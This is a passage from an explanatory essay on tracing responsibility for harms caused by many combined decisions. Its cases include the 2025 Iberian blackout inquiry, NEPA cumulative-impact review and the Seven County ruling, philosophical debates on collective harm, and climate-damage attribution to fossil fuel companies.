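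A company that would rather stagger its approvals could introduce A everywhere and then add B at a few randomly chosen hospitals at a time. The gap between steps has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. Three months might be enough for a drug shortage, but it would have been too short to reveal any harm in the German petrol market.

Websites have more experience with this than anyone else, because they run many *A/B tests* at once. Each test shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. *interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) gives an example in which two changes each raise sales on their own, but sales halve among users who see both.

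Such clashes seem to be uncommon. Microsoft usually warns its readers about every small flaw in a test, but its *A/B Interactions* (2023) says interactions are less of a problem than they might think. However, large companies often overlap tests only when they think an interaction is unlikely, so the low rate partly reflects their caution. Website tests also tend to be too short to show an effect that takes a year to develop. The rate for approved plans could well be higher.

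Keeping A/B tests separate takes longer than letting them overlap. Analytics Toolkit's *Running Multiple A/B Tests at The Same Time* considers a site with 10,000 users a month and two tests that need 5,000 users each. Running the tests one after the other takes a month. Giving each test its own half of the users also takes a month, and it misses interactions between the tests. If every user enters both tests, with a separate random draw for each, both finish in half a month. All four combinations occur, and about 1,250 users see both changes.

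When two plans can't safely overlap, approval of one has to wait, and the organisation loses what that plan would have gained in the meantime. Suppose plan B would save €20,000 a month, so delaying it for six months costs €120,000. If the delay would prevent a clash with plan A that would cause €5 million of harm, it is worth the cost only when the chance of a clash is above 2.4%. For most pairs of plans the chance is probably well below that, but it may not be for two plans that affect the same drug at the same hospital.

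## The Iberian blackout of 2025: an inquiry that found no single cause

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. Investigators had only the day's records and computer models to work out what would have happened without one of the causes. They had a single event on one grid to study, whereas the economists who studied German petrol stations could compare hundreds of small markets.

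ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. After ten months, the panel published a 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. The report explains in detail how the grid collapsed but does not assign blame.

### How high voltage spread

Electrical equipment works safely only within a range of voltages. Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends heavily on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth through the lines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power stations can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and so can *shunt reactors*, large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

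Power stations also have protection devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high. When a station that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises for every station still connected, and another may disconnect for the same reason.

The first large loss followed this pattern. According to Modern Power Systems, the voltage on the 220 kV side of a transformer reached 242.9 kV and triggered a protection device. The device disconnected a unit that had been absorbing reactive power to hold down an already high voltage.

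Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets out the sequence in the panel's report. Voltages began to climb at 12:32:00, as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. The transformer, near Granada, tripped 57 seconds later, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. At 12:33:16 the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, then another 928 MW across several provinces within the next two seconds. Including smaller losses, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW in 78 seconds.

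Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Automatic emergency plans then cut off some customers, as engineers had designed them to. But those plans were meant mainly for a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

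### The plan for 28 April

*Synchronous* power stations, such as nuclear and gas plants, have heavy generators that spin in step with the grid. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, relied on these stations to adjust reactive power as the voltage changed, and chose a day ahead which ones to run for that purpose.

For 28 April, the grid operator scheduled ten power plants to help control the voltage. A government committee found that the number that finally connected was the lowest of the year and left too little capacity for this, according to El Español's *La CNMC prepara expedientes sancionadores para los posibles responsables del 'gran apagón'* (2026). The energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said in June 2025 that one of the ten had become unavailable the day before, and that the operator had calculated it did not need a replacement for the middle of the day.

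The schedule was an approved plan, and the decision to go ahead without a replacement was a second approval. Anyone reviewing that decision could have counted the remaining plants, but whether those plants were enough depended on other people's choices, including how much reactive power each plant would actually absorb and the voltage at which it would disconnect.

Outsiders cannot check the schedule plant by plant. El Español reports that the public documents give only the numbers and types of plants, and that any list of the ten plants is in confidential annexes.

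### The root cause tree

A *root cause tree* is a diagram that traces a harm back through the conditions that led to it. The panel's press presentation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), includes a simplified one. It traces the blackout to a cascade of disconnections, and the cascade to a fast rise in voltage and the small gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnected. Other branches explain why the voltage rose so fast and why so little held it down.

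The table lists five of the conditions and adds a question that the tree leaves out.

| Condition | Effect | Did it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants kept reactive power in fixed proportion to their output | They absorbed less whenever their output fell | No, Spanish rules provided for this |
| Several conventional plants fell short of their required reactive power | The grid had less support than the rules called for | Apparently, unless they had exemptions |
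| Many protection devices had unsuitable settings | Plants disconnected too soon | Some did, others only suited the grid badly |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV lines, against 420 kV in Portugal | Plants had little or no room before disconnecting | No |
| Operators damped swings in power across the grid | Lines carried less power, so the voltage rose | No, they followed an agreed protocol |

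According to Power Magazine, none of the factors in the panel's tree would have caused the collapse on its own. The same was true of the hospital's two plans, though the blackout involved many more factors.

The last row is the clearest case of a blameless contribution. In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators cut exports and reconnected lines, and the swings died down. These actions also raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range.

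The voltage had briefly been low during the same swings, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the rest by hand and did not have time. Each of these steps was sensible at the time, but together they left the grid less able to cope with what came next.

The tree stops too early for an audit of approvals. It doesn't weight the causes, and it shows conditions rather than the decisions that led to them. For example, the gap between permitted and disconnecting voltages was small because officials allowed 435 kV and engineers chose each plant's settings. An auditor would have to extend every branch to find who made each decision and when.

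The panel had reasons to stop where it did. It states that allocating liability is a matter for national authorities. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists an expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator among the panel's members. Although experts from two unaffected countries led the work, a panel with those members would have been badly placed to judge either organisation.

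### Changing one condition at a time

The panel could not repeat the day with one condition changed, so it used simulations, the closest available substitute. Once a model of the grid reproduces what happened, engineers can run it again with, for example, more equipment to absorb reactive power, and see whether the cascade still develops.

More reactive power in reserve made the difference. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, a larger margin could have prevented the cascade.

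A lack of *inertia* did not cause the blackout. Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in speed, which steadies the grid's frequency. Some commentators blamed the blackout on Spain's reliance on solar power, which has no such spinning weight. In the inquiry panel's simulations, the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe even with "significantly higher inertia values", a finding UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes from the panel's report.

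According to Agora Energiewende, Red Eléctrica had already said that inertia was irrelevant to the blackout. Agora adds that about 30% of generation was providing inertia just before the blackout, and that the grid had been stable at that level before. The operator had an interest in concluding that inertia was irrelevant, so the panel's agreement is stronger evidence than the operator's own claim.

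Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters in October 2025 that doubling the links to other countries would not have stopped the blackout either, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

The inertia result does not by itself prove that inertia was irrelevant, because a factor can contribute to a harm even when changing it alone would not help, as with the three factories on the lake. A physical explanation strengthens the case against inertia. Inertia slows changes in frequency, but these plants disconnected because of voltage.

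A larger reactive margin would have prevented the cascade, but that result is harder to turn into a finding about anyone's decision. Reactive margin is a shared reserve, like the hospital's emergency fuel, and many parties could have added to it. Red Eléctrica could have scheduled more plants or connected more reactors. The conventional plants could have absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required, and regulators could have acted years earlier to require renewable plants to respond to voltage. The result does not settle which of them should have supplied the extra margin, or whether the one missing plant would have been enough.

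### Records that did not exist

The panel says it could not establish why some plants disconnected before the blackout, because there were no usable fault recordings. The owners all said they had none to supply, according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). ECO News reports that Portuguese and French operators delivered their data on time, but that data from other companies in Spain was harder to collect.

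Even the order of some events is uncertain, because many disconnections happened almost at once and not every plant's clock was accurate enough to put them in sequence. Records dated to the day were enough to clear factory C at the lake, but here an auditor would need times accurate to a fraction of a second to distinguish the plants that drove the voltage up from those that only disconnected because it rose.

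Independent engineers broadly trust the report. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, Álvaro de la Puente Gil of the University of León calls it technically sound but not definitive in every detail. José Luis Domínguez-García of the research institute IREC says the panel simulated missing data with a realistic model. Simulation is a reasonable way to explain a collapse, but a company facing a fine could fairly object if the only evidence of its plant's behaviour came from a model.

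The Spanish government's own committee had a related difficulty. It relied on voluntarily provided evidence, and Committee 28-A's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) states that some information never arrived. Of the 67 companies and other parties the committee asked for permission to publish their data, one agreed, six asked for confidentiality, three wanted to approve the text first, and 57 gave no express permission.

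The committee also noted that information it gathered could reach authorities able to open proceedings, subject to protections against self-incrimination. A company that kept poor records, or was slow to hand over good ones, therefore risked less than one that cooperated fully. Producers that shared a substation sometimes debated whether to cooperate at all. CNMC (2026), the Spanish energy and competition regulator, has since said that shared connections need a precise division of responsibilities.

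### The operator and the generators

Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, attributes most of the failures to other companies' plants. According to a summary of its report on Watt-Logic, an energy consultant's blog, a solar plant's equipment set off an oscillation, wind and solar plants disconnected when they should not have, and plants across the system failed to provide reactive power. UKERC, a British energy research centre, also accepts that some thermal plants hired to control voltage underperformed, "perhaps critically so". It adds that the operator had asked for stricter rules for renewable plants and was still waiting for approval.

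Critics say the operator knew about the problems beforehand and ran too few plants. A member of a parliamentary inquiry said that Iberdrola and other companies had warned the operator of oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and again that morning, according to a transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament. Watt-Logic criticises the operator for relying on slow, static equipment and says that some of the operator's own transformers broke the grid rules. The generators' association, AELEC, commissioned a separate study.

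Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) describes the opposing conclusions that politicians drew from a Senate inquiry. The conservative opposition held the minister and the head of Red Eléctrica directly responsible, citing recorded calls in which operators discussed the problems months, weeks and hours beforehand. The governing Socialists called the blackout "multifactorial", which the opposition sees as a way to dilute responsibility.

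Much of this dispute is about which baseline to use. If every plant had supplied the reactive power it owed, the schedule might have been adequate, so against that baseline the plants' shortfall looks like the cause. The other baseline is how the plants actually performed, and against it the schedule was inadequate. This second baseline is fairer to the generators if the operator knew about the shortfall. Thompson's point about predictable failures applies here, because a competent operator should have planned for the shortfall if plants had been underperforming for months.

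None of that excuses the plants' poor performance. Both sides could be right about each other, in which case the blackout would not have happened unless so few plants had been scheduled and those plants had performed poorly.

### Breaking a rule and causing a blackout

On 17 April 2026, CNMC began opening formal proceedings against companies in the sector. A week later, CNMC (2026) said it had found signs of breaches, some of them prolonged, that would have affected the grid. It added that this did not in itself mean the companies had caused the blackout, because the incident had many causes. Some of the conduct took place on days other than the day of the blackout.

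That accurately describes what such proceedings can show, though it can sound evasive. Conventional plants, for example, must match their reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time. A plant could meet that rule over many hours and still absorb too little at 12:32 on 28 April, or fall short in most hours but perform perfectly in the critical minutes.

A made-up example shows how much breaking a rule can differ from causing the harm. According to Power Magazine, Spanish plants had to stay connected up to either 435 kV or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Suppose three plants share a line, the voltage reaches 435 kV, and each plant that disconnects raises it by 3 kV.

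| Plant | May disconnect at | Actually disconnects at | Broke the rule? | If it had held on until 440 kV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 kV | 435 kV | No | No plant lost |
| 2 | 440 kV | 437 kV | Yes | Only plant 1 lost |
| 3 | 440 kV | 439 kV | Yes | All three lost anyway |

Plant 1 disconnects first, which raises the voltage to 438 kV. This causes plant 2 to disconnect, which raises the voltage to 441 kV, and plant 3 then disconnects too. Plant 1 starts the cascade but complies with every rule. Plant 2 breaks a rule, and its breach lets the cascade spread. Plant 3 breaks the same rule, but its breach changes nothing because the voltage would have passed 440 kV anyway.

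A regulator who inspected the settings would fine plants 2 and 3 but not plant 1, although an engineer trying to prevent the next cascade would start with plant 1 or with the rule that let it disconnect so early. The regulator could find both breaches without any record of the day, but filling in the last column requires the voltage at each moment and a model of how it would have changed.

Official thresholds can hide a cause in the same way. ENTSO-E's scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds, according to the part of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Spain therefore had no high-voltage violation on that scale, even though this was the first European blackout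 caused by high voltage. The earlier oscillations did not count as violations either.

The role of the regulator, CNMC, is the hardest to describe as a breach. In June 2020 it asked Red Eléctrica for a proposal that covered voltage control. It received a first version in 2021 and approved new rules in June 2025, about seven weeks after the blackout. Cani Fernández, CNMC's president at the time, defended that pace in a hearing transcribed by Congreso de los Diputados (2026). She said CNMC ran a pilot project first because generators had said they lacked the capabilities the operator wanted. She also argued that the rules already in force were sufficient to manage the grid on the day of the blackout.

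The panel, by contrast, found that the old rules did not specify how quickly conventional plants should respond and set no financial penalty for falling short. Both positions may be true, since the old rules might have been enough if everyone had followed them. But HuffPost's *Competencia abre una batería de expedientes sancionadores por el gran apagón* (2026) reports that the European inquiry identified failings by the regulator, among others. The proceedings against the companies will not examine whether CNMC should have acted sooner.

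### Fines, and whom to sue

By 24 April 2026 there were 35 proceedings, according to El Periódico's *Competencia abre otra batería de expedientes sancionadores por el gran apagón* (2026). At that point, only the case against Red Eléctrica concerned a possible "very serious" breach. The cases against the generators involved conduct over the previous two years that, on the initial view, had not put the supply at risk. If that view holds, those companies could be fined for breaches that came to light because of the blackout but had little to do with it.

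The cases have moved slowly. Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) reported that up to €558 million in possible fines was still unresolved when Fernández's term ended in June. In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

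By 3 December the regulator, CNMC, had calculated the first proposed fines, for minor breaches, and was preparing to notify the companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). CNMC might reduce some cases from serious to minor. Three cases were by then classed as "very serious", including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia.

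Readers can easily mistake a fine for a finding of cause. The same El Español page links to an article whose headline says CNMC considers Red Eléctrica responsible for the blackout, which goes well beyond the regulator's own statement. In Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*, the nuclear industry's association says the proceedings concern operating procedures and market matters and have nothing to do with the blackout. That goes too far the other way, since CNMC opened the proceedings after investigating the blackout and thinks the conduct affected the grid.

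People who lost money need to prove more than a breach to recover it. The oil companies Repsol and Moeve announced claims of €175 million and €50 million, and insurers including Mapfre wanted to recover what they had paid to customers. González (2026) writes in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* that the problem was working out whom to sue, and that CNMC chose to "lump everyone together" because conclusive evidence of liability was so hard to find.

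A final decision against a generator would help a claimant prove fault. The claimant would still have to connect that fault to the blackout, and the generator could cite the panel's conclusion that many factors combined to cause it. Courts have rules for dividing liability among several contributors, but someone first has to establish who the contributors were. Repsol may be on both sides of that argument, because it is also one of the companies CNMC is investigating.

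## Environmental permits: small approvals that add up

The thin safety margin on Spain's grid came from many separate choices, and nobody approved the combined result. The economist Alfred Kahn called this pattern the *tyranny of small decisions* in 1966. His example was Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains even though most residents would have preferred to keep them. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, explains that people chose, one trip at a time, to go by car, bus or plane, and together those choices ended the service. Kahn adds, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), that a hundred consumers can make individual choices that together produce a result they would have voted against.

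William Odum, an ecologist at the University of Virginia, thought much environmental damage happened through many small decisions. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. People converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses, and nobody ever decided whether half the marshes should be converted. Odum believed the public would probably have voted to keep them, though he cited no survey.

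Suppose one such marsh covered 1,000 hectares and officials approved 500 requests to fill in a hectare each. An auditor could easily state what each approval did, since each destroyed 0.1% of the marsh, but would find no major decision in the files. If the marsh's birds needed 600 hectares, the 401st approval would have driven them out. Refusing any one of the 500 requests would not have kept them, because only 501 hectares would have remained.

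Odum's account of the Florida Everglades is harder to audit because it involved different kinds of decisions. People added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water. Less water flowed into the national park, droughts became more severe and fires burned hotter. Odum could not see how anyone would reverse the "decision" to degrade the Everglades, understandably, since there was no single approval to withdraw. He wanted higher levels of government to take charge of such problems, but expected little from them because politicians find it easier to rule on a single tract of land.

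### Considering proposals together

By then, American law had tried to make officials consider the combined effects of their decisions. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an *environmental impact statement* before it approves a major action that would significantly affect the environment. NEPA sets no limit on the damage, so an agency can approve a project that it predicts will cause serious harm, provided it has considered the harm first.

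In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted one impact statement for all coal development in the Northern Great Plains, where federal officials were approving leases and mining plans individually. The Supreme Court rejected the demand because no agency had proposed a plan for the whole region, so there was nothing definite to assess.

But the Court accepted part of their argument. If several coal proposals with a cumulative effect on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their consequences together. Officials had already written a six-volume joint statement for mining projects in the Powder River Basin.

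This was combination-level review, but agencies had wide discretion over which proposals to combine. The environmental groups said that each new mine would leave less water for the others. The government replied that the region had many independent water sources and only 30 active or proposed mines in 90,000 square miles. The Court left such questions to the agencies' experts unless a challenger could show that an agency's choice was arbitrary. If the experts were wrong about the water, separate reviews would miss how each mine reduced the others' supply.

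The ruling also let agencies approve one mine on the basis of its own statement and then treat it as part of the existing environment when they assessed the rest. The baseline therefore depended on the order of approval, as it does in Uber's queue for software changes. Officials would compare each new mine with the landscape as earlier mines had left it, so only the early ones would be compared with nearly undamaged land.

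In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules that went further. They defined a *cumulative impact* as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out, and stated that individually minor actions can be significant together. A federal official reviewing an application to fill one hectare of marsh now had to count the hectares already lost and those likely to follow, including any that private owners could fill without federal permission.

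### How an agency adds up the effects

A 1997 handbook from the Council divides a cumulative assessment into eleven steps. Most of the work is deciding which resource to study, what area and time period to cover, which other actions to include, and how much change the resource can withstand.

Suppose a company wants to build a bottling plant beside a creek. Officials choose the creek's trout as the resource to study. Their study covers the stretch above the next tributary in late summer, when the water is lowest, over the coming ten years. Biologists estimate that the trout need a flow of at least 60 litres per second.

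| Action | Water it takes (litres per second) | Flow left in the creek |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Past and present: farms | 22 | 78 |
| Approved but not yet built: housing estate | 9 | 69 |
| Proposed: bottling plant | 5 | 64 |
| Foreseeable: golf course | 6 | 58 |

A reviewer who considered only the plant would see that it takes 5% of the natural flow and leaves 95 litres per second, far more than the trout need. The full assessment shows that the trout will probably not survive if all the plans go ahead.

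Every choice behind the table can change that result. If officials decide that the golf course is too speculative to count, the calculated flow stays at 64, above the 60 the trout need. If they measure below the tributary, which adds another 40 litres per second, the result is 98, although the fish upstream are no better off. If they treat today's 78 as the normal flow, they may never report that the farms have already taken more than half of the 40 litres that could be removed without harming the trout. The figure of 60 is an estimate, and for many species there is no good estimate.

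Even a completed assessment doesn't determine whether to refuse the plant or the golf course, because any large enough cut would be enough. But a later auditor can use the assessment, like a running balance for the hospital's fuel reserve, to see the total that each official saw.

### Splitting a project to avoid review

Any rule that applies only above a certain size gives applicants a reason to stay below that size. *Segmentation* means dividing one project into smaller ones so that each seems to have little effect. If full review applied only to developments of more than 50 homes, a builder who wanted 120 could submit three applications for 40 homes each. The 1978 rules barred agencies from breaking an action into small parts to avoid a finding of significance.

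Agencies can split their own projects too. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road into a roadless part of a national forest without assessing the timber sales that would follow, which it called too speculative. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to assess them together, because loggers could not remove the timber without the road and nobody would have built the road without the timber. The court also found the sales certain enough to assess, since the Forest Service had used them to justify the cost of the road.

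*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) cites the Federal Highway Administration's rules as an example of an explicit ban. A section of highway that an agency reviews separately must have sensible end points, be useful even if nobody builds the next section, and leave open the choices about later sections. Without that last condition, an agency could build a road up to the edge of a park and then claim that the only reasonable route was through it.

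The test of independent usefulness works well for the logging road, which had no use apart from logging. It works less well for the builder, because 40 homes are useful without another 80. It doesn't apply to the marshes, where each owner had a separate purpose and nobody was splitting up a project. Those cases depend on the cumulative impact rule, so if a government drops that rule, a ban on segmentation won't replace it.

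### Evidence from courts and assessments

*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* reports that environmental plaintiffs had lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court had decided by the time of its latest ruling on the law, in 2025. In each case, the plaintiffs had won in a lower court and the other side had appealed. This record shows that the Supreme Court read the law more narrowly than the lower courts did, but it doesn't measure how often agencies carried out cumulative assessments badly, because many of the cases concerned other duties and most disputes never reach the Supreme Court.

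Winning in a lower court also had limited practical value, because the usual remedy was to halt the project until the agency wrote a better statement. Justice Marshall warned in his partial dissent in *Kleppe* that an agency asked to write a statement after making its basic decision would be tempted to use it to justify that decision.

Burris and Canter reviewed environmental assessments, the shorter reports that agencies write when they expect no significant effect, in a 1997 paper titled *Cumulative Impacts Are Not Properly Addressed in Environmental Assessments*. This weakness is serious because small projects usually get the shorter report, and cumulative harm comes from small projects.

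Officials may be unable to do much even with a good assessment. Kranz and Perls point out that most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time. Officials who know that several factories already pollute a neighbourhood too much can still lack explicit authority to refuse another factory that meets its own limits.

### Removing the rules

The first Trump administration rewrote the Council's rules in 2020. It deleted the definition of cumulative impact and stated that an agency was not responsible for an effect just because the effect passed the but-for test. The Biden administration restored direct, indirect and cumulative effects in 2022, then revised the rules again in 2024.

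In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to write binding rules. The following month, the Council withdrew all of them and advised agencies to avoid the concept of cumulative impacts in their own procedures. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which finalized the withdrawal, explains that the Council has no authority to bind other agencies without the order. The Council received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and none changed its conclusion.

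The Council's reason concerns who may issue rules, not whether adding up effects is worthwhile. The Supreme Court addressed the second question more directly in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

### A railway without its oil

Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin to the national rail network, so that the basin's waxy crude oil could reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote an environmental impact statement and approved the line in 2021. The Board did not analyse the effects of extra drilling in the basin or extra refining on the Gulf Coast. A county in Colorado and several environmental groups sued.

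The appeals court sided with them. More oil production was the "undisputed purpose" of the railway, and the court thought the Board could have refused permission if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

The Court was concerned partly about workload, because agencies that feared lawsuits were writing ever longer statements. It said delays had led to "fewer and more expensive railroads, airports, wind turbines" and other projects, in a passage quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie. The Court told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable decision about what to include in its statement. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article on the case from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this deference and argues that lower courts had turned a procedural duty into something "oftentimes fatal to federal projects".

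Kranz and Perls dispute part of the diagnosis, citing research that finds NEPA rarely causes long delays and that many of the long delays it does cause result from understaffing and inconsistent standards. Still, an agency can't study every possible effect of a railway.

The Court's other main reason was that the Board has no authority over drilling or refining, and other people would have to start those projects. Railways also have a legal duty to carry any lawful freight customers bring. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reports that the Board had said it had no role in deciding where the oil went or how people used it. Justice Sotomayor, writing for three of the eight justices, would have decided the case on this ground alone, because the Board could not reject the line to prevent harm from the products carried on it.

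The majority also said that judges "may not invoke but-for causation or mere foreseeability" to make an agency study every project that might follow from the current one, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS reverses DC Circuit, narrows environmental statute*. A separate project can break the chain of causation, though the agency may still have to consider pollution that travels far from the current project, such as run-off into a river.

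Before the ruling, legal scholars had criticized the argument that another person's act breaks the chain of causation. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024) points out that someone who causes an injury generally stays liable even if another person's foreseeable act came in between. The same blog's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) objects that the Court's limits have no basis in NEPA's wording.

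The Court assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls reply that the Court offered no evidence for this, and that more projects may become exempt from review. Even if the assumption were correct, and the Board reviewed the railway, another agency the wells and a third the refineries, none of them would have to assess all three together. The hospital's two plans were likewise approved because no one had to assess them together.

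Federal agencies quickly relied on the ruling. In June 2025, the Interior Department approved the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana, whose coal goes to Japan and South Korea. The department said it did not have to analyse the effects of burning the coal because it had no control over the burning. According to Baker Donelson's *Seven County Infrastructure Coal. v. Eagle Cnty., Colo*, an appeals court held in an Alaskan oil case that officials did not have to evaluate possible future projects or geographically separate ones.

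In February 2026, Interior rescinded more than 80% of its own NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The department, which handles the coal leases that were at issue in *Kleppe*, now keeps its policies in a handbook. No government-wide rule now requires cumulative assessment, and each agency's own procedures are the main framework, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. NEPA remains in force, *Seven County* did not overrule *Kleppe*, and agencies may analyse more than the minimum. But an official who considers only the permit under review faces much less legal risk than in 2024.

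As a result, a future auditor will have less evidence. If an agency skips the cumulative assessment, the file won't show how close the creek was to its limit when an official approved the plant, and the official can truthfully say that nobody was required to find out.

### Can one harmless approval be wrong?

The legal dispute raises a moral question about approvals that are each too small to make a noticeable difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example he called the Harmless Torturers. At first, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Each torturer presses a button a thousand times, and every press increases the victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, until the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses the button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has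 made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On his view, people act wrongly if they know that the acts together cause suffering and believe that enough others will join in. An official who approves filling one hectare of marsh when the cumulative total is on file seems to meet that condition, but one who has never seen the total may not.

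Deciding which approvals belong to the set is harder. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The birds would still have had enough room after 400 of the 500 approved fillings, so refusing any 100 would have saved them. Every approval belongs to some group of 100, and there is no basis for blaming one of these groups rather than another.

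Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denied that acts like the torturers' could all be harmless. Suppose we ask a victim how much it hurts before the first press and again after each one. The victim says "not at all" at the start and "terribly" at the end. If no press changed the answer, the first and last answers would be the same, so at least one press must make a difference that the victim notices. None of the torturers knows which press that will be, so each risks causing harm.

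Kagan thinks this risk is enough to make the act wrong. He compares the act to buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another 25 each time he sells 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect is 25 × 1/25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird individually.

This argument suits a reviewer better than an auditor. A reviewer looking ahead can assign each approval an equal share of the risk. Afterwards, an auditor with dated records can see that one purchase triggered the order and the other 24 did not, so equal shares no longer apply.

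Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that a victim's answer can change even when the feeling doesn't, because words for pain are vague. The victim has to switch from "mild" to "moderate" somewhere, and may do so between two settings that feel exactly the same. She also doubted that the expected harm is always large enough, even where there is a real threshold.

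The creek example supports that second doubt. If officials know the flow will be 69 litres per second without the bottling plant and 64 with it, and expect no further projects, the plant has no chance of taking the flow below 60. Kagan's argument then gives them no reason to refuse it. Better measurement removes the risk from most approvals and concentrates it on the few that come close to the limit. His argument is therefore strongest where nobody has done a cumulative assessment.

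Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. The act helps as long as the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. On this view, an official who refused the 100th request to fill in the marsh could have helped save the birds, because it was not yet settled whether they would survive, but one who refused the 450th could not, because the birds had already lost the land they needed.

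## Carbon emitters and drug makers: dividing harm by share

An official who approves filling in a hectare of marsh leaves a dated file. Nobody can trace a heatwave to one company's carbon emissions in this way, because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES faced a similar difficulty. They knew the drug had injured them, but not which of about 200 companies had made the pills.

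With both carbon emitters and drug makers, people have tried to assign shares of the harm instead of finding a culprit. Climate scientists calculate emitters' shares with a model, while courts can set drug makers' shares by a legal rule.

### Taking one company out of the climate

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, apply the but-for test to fossil fuel companies by simulating the climate without one company's emissions. They count emissions from the company's own operations and from burning the fuel it sold.

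1. **From emissions to warming.** They run a simple climate model, FaIR, with all human emissions, then again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. They repeat this with 1,001 combinations of settings, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds. Without Chevron, the world in 2020 is about 0.025°C cooler, out of more than 1°C of warming.
2. **From warming to extreme heat.** FaIR gives only one temperature for the whole planet. Callahan and Mankin therefore use 80 runs of larger climate models to estimate how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each state or province for every degree of global warming. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036°C hotter on average between 1991 and 2020.
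3. **From heat to money.** Using economic records from 1979 to 2016, they estimate how hotter days affect growth. An extra 1°C on the five hottest days costs tropical regions more than one percentage point of growth, while temperate regions see only modest effects. The calculation lets each economy recover over the next two or three years. The company's contribution is the difference in income between the two versions of history.

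| Emissions removed | Heat losses avoided, 1991–2020 (trillions of 2020 US dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 companies studied | 28 | 12–49 |
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
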